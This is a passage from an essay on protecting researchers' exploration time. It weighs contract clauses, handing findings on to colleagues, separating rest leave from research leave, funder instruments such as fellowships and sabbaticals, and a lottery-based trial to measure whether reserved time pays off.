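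Unlike a custom such as 3M's, a contract gives a researcher something to point to when a supervisor objects. But at Google and Atlassian, which Arling and colleagues cite as models, people had permission but not enough hours. A clause granting 20 percent will fail in the same way if the main project still requires a full-time person. The NIH rule is better drafted because it limits other duties as well as protecting the research.

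The white paper proposes that people on temporary contracts could use the time to finish projects from their previous job, which is useful but isn't exploration. According to the paper, people on two-year contracts spend much of that period settling into a new country and applying for the next post. In the survey behind the paper, 89 percent of respondents wanted to stay in particle physics, but only 45 percent thought their chances were at least okay. Until that changes, a free day is likely to go to job applications. Arling and colleagues separately call for contracts of three years or more.

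### Giving colleagues time to use the result

A finding is worth little if nobody but its author adopts it. In *Adopting Embedded AI Through an Innovation Team*, Stray, Østvold and colleagues (2026) studied a temporary team of seven experienced people at a Norwegian financial company with about 2,300 employees. The team was set up to build AI features for the company's existing products, and it had nearly ideal conditions for exploration. Management set the goal, let the team choose its methods, and funded it a year at a time. The team did not have to maintain what it built, because its members thought maintenance would soon crowd out new work.

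Its main project was a system to read documents in insurance cases. A permanent team of about ten ran the software that the system had to fit into, and would eventually take over the system as well. The new system wasn't in that team's plans, and one member said that with luck they could give AI work 10 percent of their time. The innovators waited for the permanent team to approve their code, and wrote in a review that the collaboration sometimes felt like "a cold shoulder." The permanent team had complaints too. An AI component had gone into an application that advisers used every day, and the application's developers heard about the change only after it had caused disruptions.

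Stray and colleagues stopped collecting data before the planned handover, so their study doesn't show whether the system succeeded. The study also covers only one company, where the team was exploring methods for a goal that management had set. Still, the mechanism they describe is plausible. Freeing one group from maintenance leaves that work to another group, which then has no time to take up the new work.

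The 20-person organization could reserve four of its 24 person-months for colleagues to try out what the explorers found. That leaves 10 blocks instead of 12. Colleagues would still adopt more findings overall if the share they adopt rises by more than a fifth, for example from 50 percent to above 60. With so few findings a year, the organization needn't assign the reserved months in advance. It can release them when somebody has something worth trying, and use them for blocks if nobody does.

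### Keeping rest separate

Leave for rest and leave for research need separate budgets and rules. If one kind of leave covers both, a tired researcher has to invent a project to get a break, which leads to a weak project and little rest.

Durfee's three-month sabbaticals for nonprofit directors are a good model for rest. The foundation prohibits work and any other activity with specific goals. Nobody from the office may call except in a true emergency, and one organization required the acting director and the board chair to agree that it was one. Afterward the director sends in a short, informal report, sometimes consisting of photographs or poetry. Durfee supports the search for new ideas through a separate program, the Stanton Fellowship, which Opportunities for Youth's *Apply for the Stanton Fellowship 2026* (2026) describes as funding and time to explore solutions to the region's problems.

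An employer should not copy the Durfee Foundation's selection process. Each round has had 25 to 40 applicants, almost all well qualified, for six places. The foundation warns that applicants have to face their own stress and possible burnout to write the application, which can make a refusal hard to take. A research organization can avoid this by granting rest by length of service. One month every two years would take 10 person-months a year from the 20-person organization, on top of the 24 for exploration. Operations staff should be eligible too. Most of the programs that Stanford Social Innovation Review looked at were for chief executives, but other staff also get tired.

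### What a funder can pay for

Funders can't reorganize a laboratory's week, but they can pay for the time in several ways.

| Instrument | Whom it suits | How people could abuse it | A safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrestricted share of each grant | Teams with many small ideas | Directors spend it on overruns in assigned work | Ask which researchers got the hours |
| A personal fellowship | Someone changing fields, or whose employer dislikes the new direction | The employer leaves the old duties in place, or the fellow relabels old work | Cap other duties in the award letter |
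| A paid sabbatical for rest | Exhausted staff with a job to return to | The employer uses it to avoid fixing the workload | Ask what will change when the person returns |
| Follow-on money with a fixed decision date | Someone whose result has outgrown the reserved time | Researchers oversell early results, or explore only what the funder likes | Agree on the test before the work starts |

An unrestricted share is the quickest to use, since nobody has to apply. Making the grant itself longer or larger may do less than funders hope. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked 4,175 American professors how a hypothetical grant would change their research, randomly varying its size and length. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks only if they had tenure. Professors leaned toward expanding existing projects with larger grants and toward new directions with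 smaller ones. All of these effects were small. Changing a grant's size or length by 15 to 30 percent shifted the choice of strategy by only 1 or 2 percentage points.

Only about 3 percent of the people contacted completed the survey, and professors may not use a grant the way they say they would. Myers and Tham varied only money and time, so their result doesn't contradict the HHMI study, whose investigators also had a lenient first review. Their result suggests that a longer grant won't lead a researcher whose own job ends next year to take more risks. For safety researchers on short contracts, a funder might get more exploration by guaranteeing the salary than by extending the project.

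The Simons Foundation's *Pivot Fellowship* (2026) pays an established scientist's salary for a year in a new field, with a $10,000 allowance, and gives $50,000 to the mentor whose laboratory the fellow joins. The employer must agree to a full year of leave. Afterward the fellow may be able to apply for follow-on funding of up to $1.5 million over five years. Even a well-designed program like this one can be slow. Applications closed in May 2026, decisions come in the fall, and winners have 18 months to begin. A fellow who uses all of that time will finish the training year in the spring of 2029.

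A funder with a short horizon could promise a yes-or-no decision within 30 days of the end of an exploration block. At an average of 1.2 findings a year from an organization of 20 people, the funder would seldom have more than two or three such decisions to make in a year.

Some charities worry that a paid sabbatical will finance a leader's move to another employer, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Break Between Good Deeds*. The University of California deals with this risk by requiring professors to return for at least as long as they were away or refund the salary. An employer has good reason to want that rule, but a funder that supports the whole field has less, since it loses nothing when a researcher moves to a more useful job at another safety organization.

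### A fair trial

Organizations could learn much more than 3M or Google did, at almost no extra cost, because they can't release everyone at once anyway. The 20-person organization could set the order of the blocks by lot instead of by seniority or a manager's opinion. Twelve people would go in the first year, and the other eight would serve as a comparison group until their turn came.

Before the draw, all 20 should each write down the idea they would most like to test. At the end of the year, the organization can count how many of the eight who were waiting tested theirs anyway. If most of them went ahead, as NIH's rejected applicants often did, the reserved time adds little, however good the findings look.

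Whoever runs the trial also has to check that people got the time. *EngThrive* (2026), a framework for measuring how software developers work, estimates the hours left for creating something new by subtracting meetings, incidents and failed builds from uninterrupted time. It adds a short survey about how people divided their week. Its measure counts assigned features as new work, so a trial of exploration time would also need a question about who chose the task. Weekly surveys are probably enough for 20 people, and less intrusive than tracking software.

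Everyone who takes a block should log each direction on the day they start it, and later add why they stopped. NSF had no such record. It had not set goals for its scheme or regularly collected results, and the nine participants the auditors interviewed had reported to their supervisors only orally. A log that includes failures would also let the organization calculate a success rate.

As the main outcome, the organization could count how many colleagues are using a finding six months later without being told to. The count should include colleagues who dropped a method because somebody showed that it didn't work. An outside researcher could judge the most important cases without knowing which came from reserved time. The organization should also record which assigned projects fell behind schedule.

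If someone in the first group finds a better method and the eight who are waiting adopt it, both groups' work improves and the gap between them shrinks, even though the scheme has worked. A funder with many grantees can avoid this problem by drawing lots between whole organizations, with some starting this year and the rest next year.

A trial of protected time would need about 140 researchers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of telling a 10 percent rate of valuable findings from a 2 percent rate, at the usual standard of statistical significance. That is 14 organizations of 20 people across both groups, and more if colleagues in the same organization tend to succeed or fail together. A single organization can still learn within a year whether its staff took the time, whether they tried anything they wouldn't have tried otherwise, and whether anyone else used the results.
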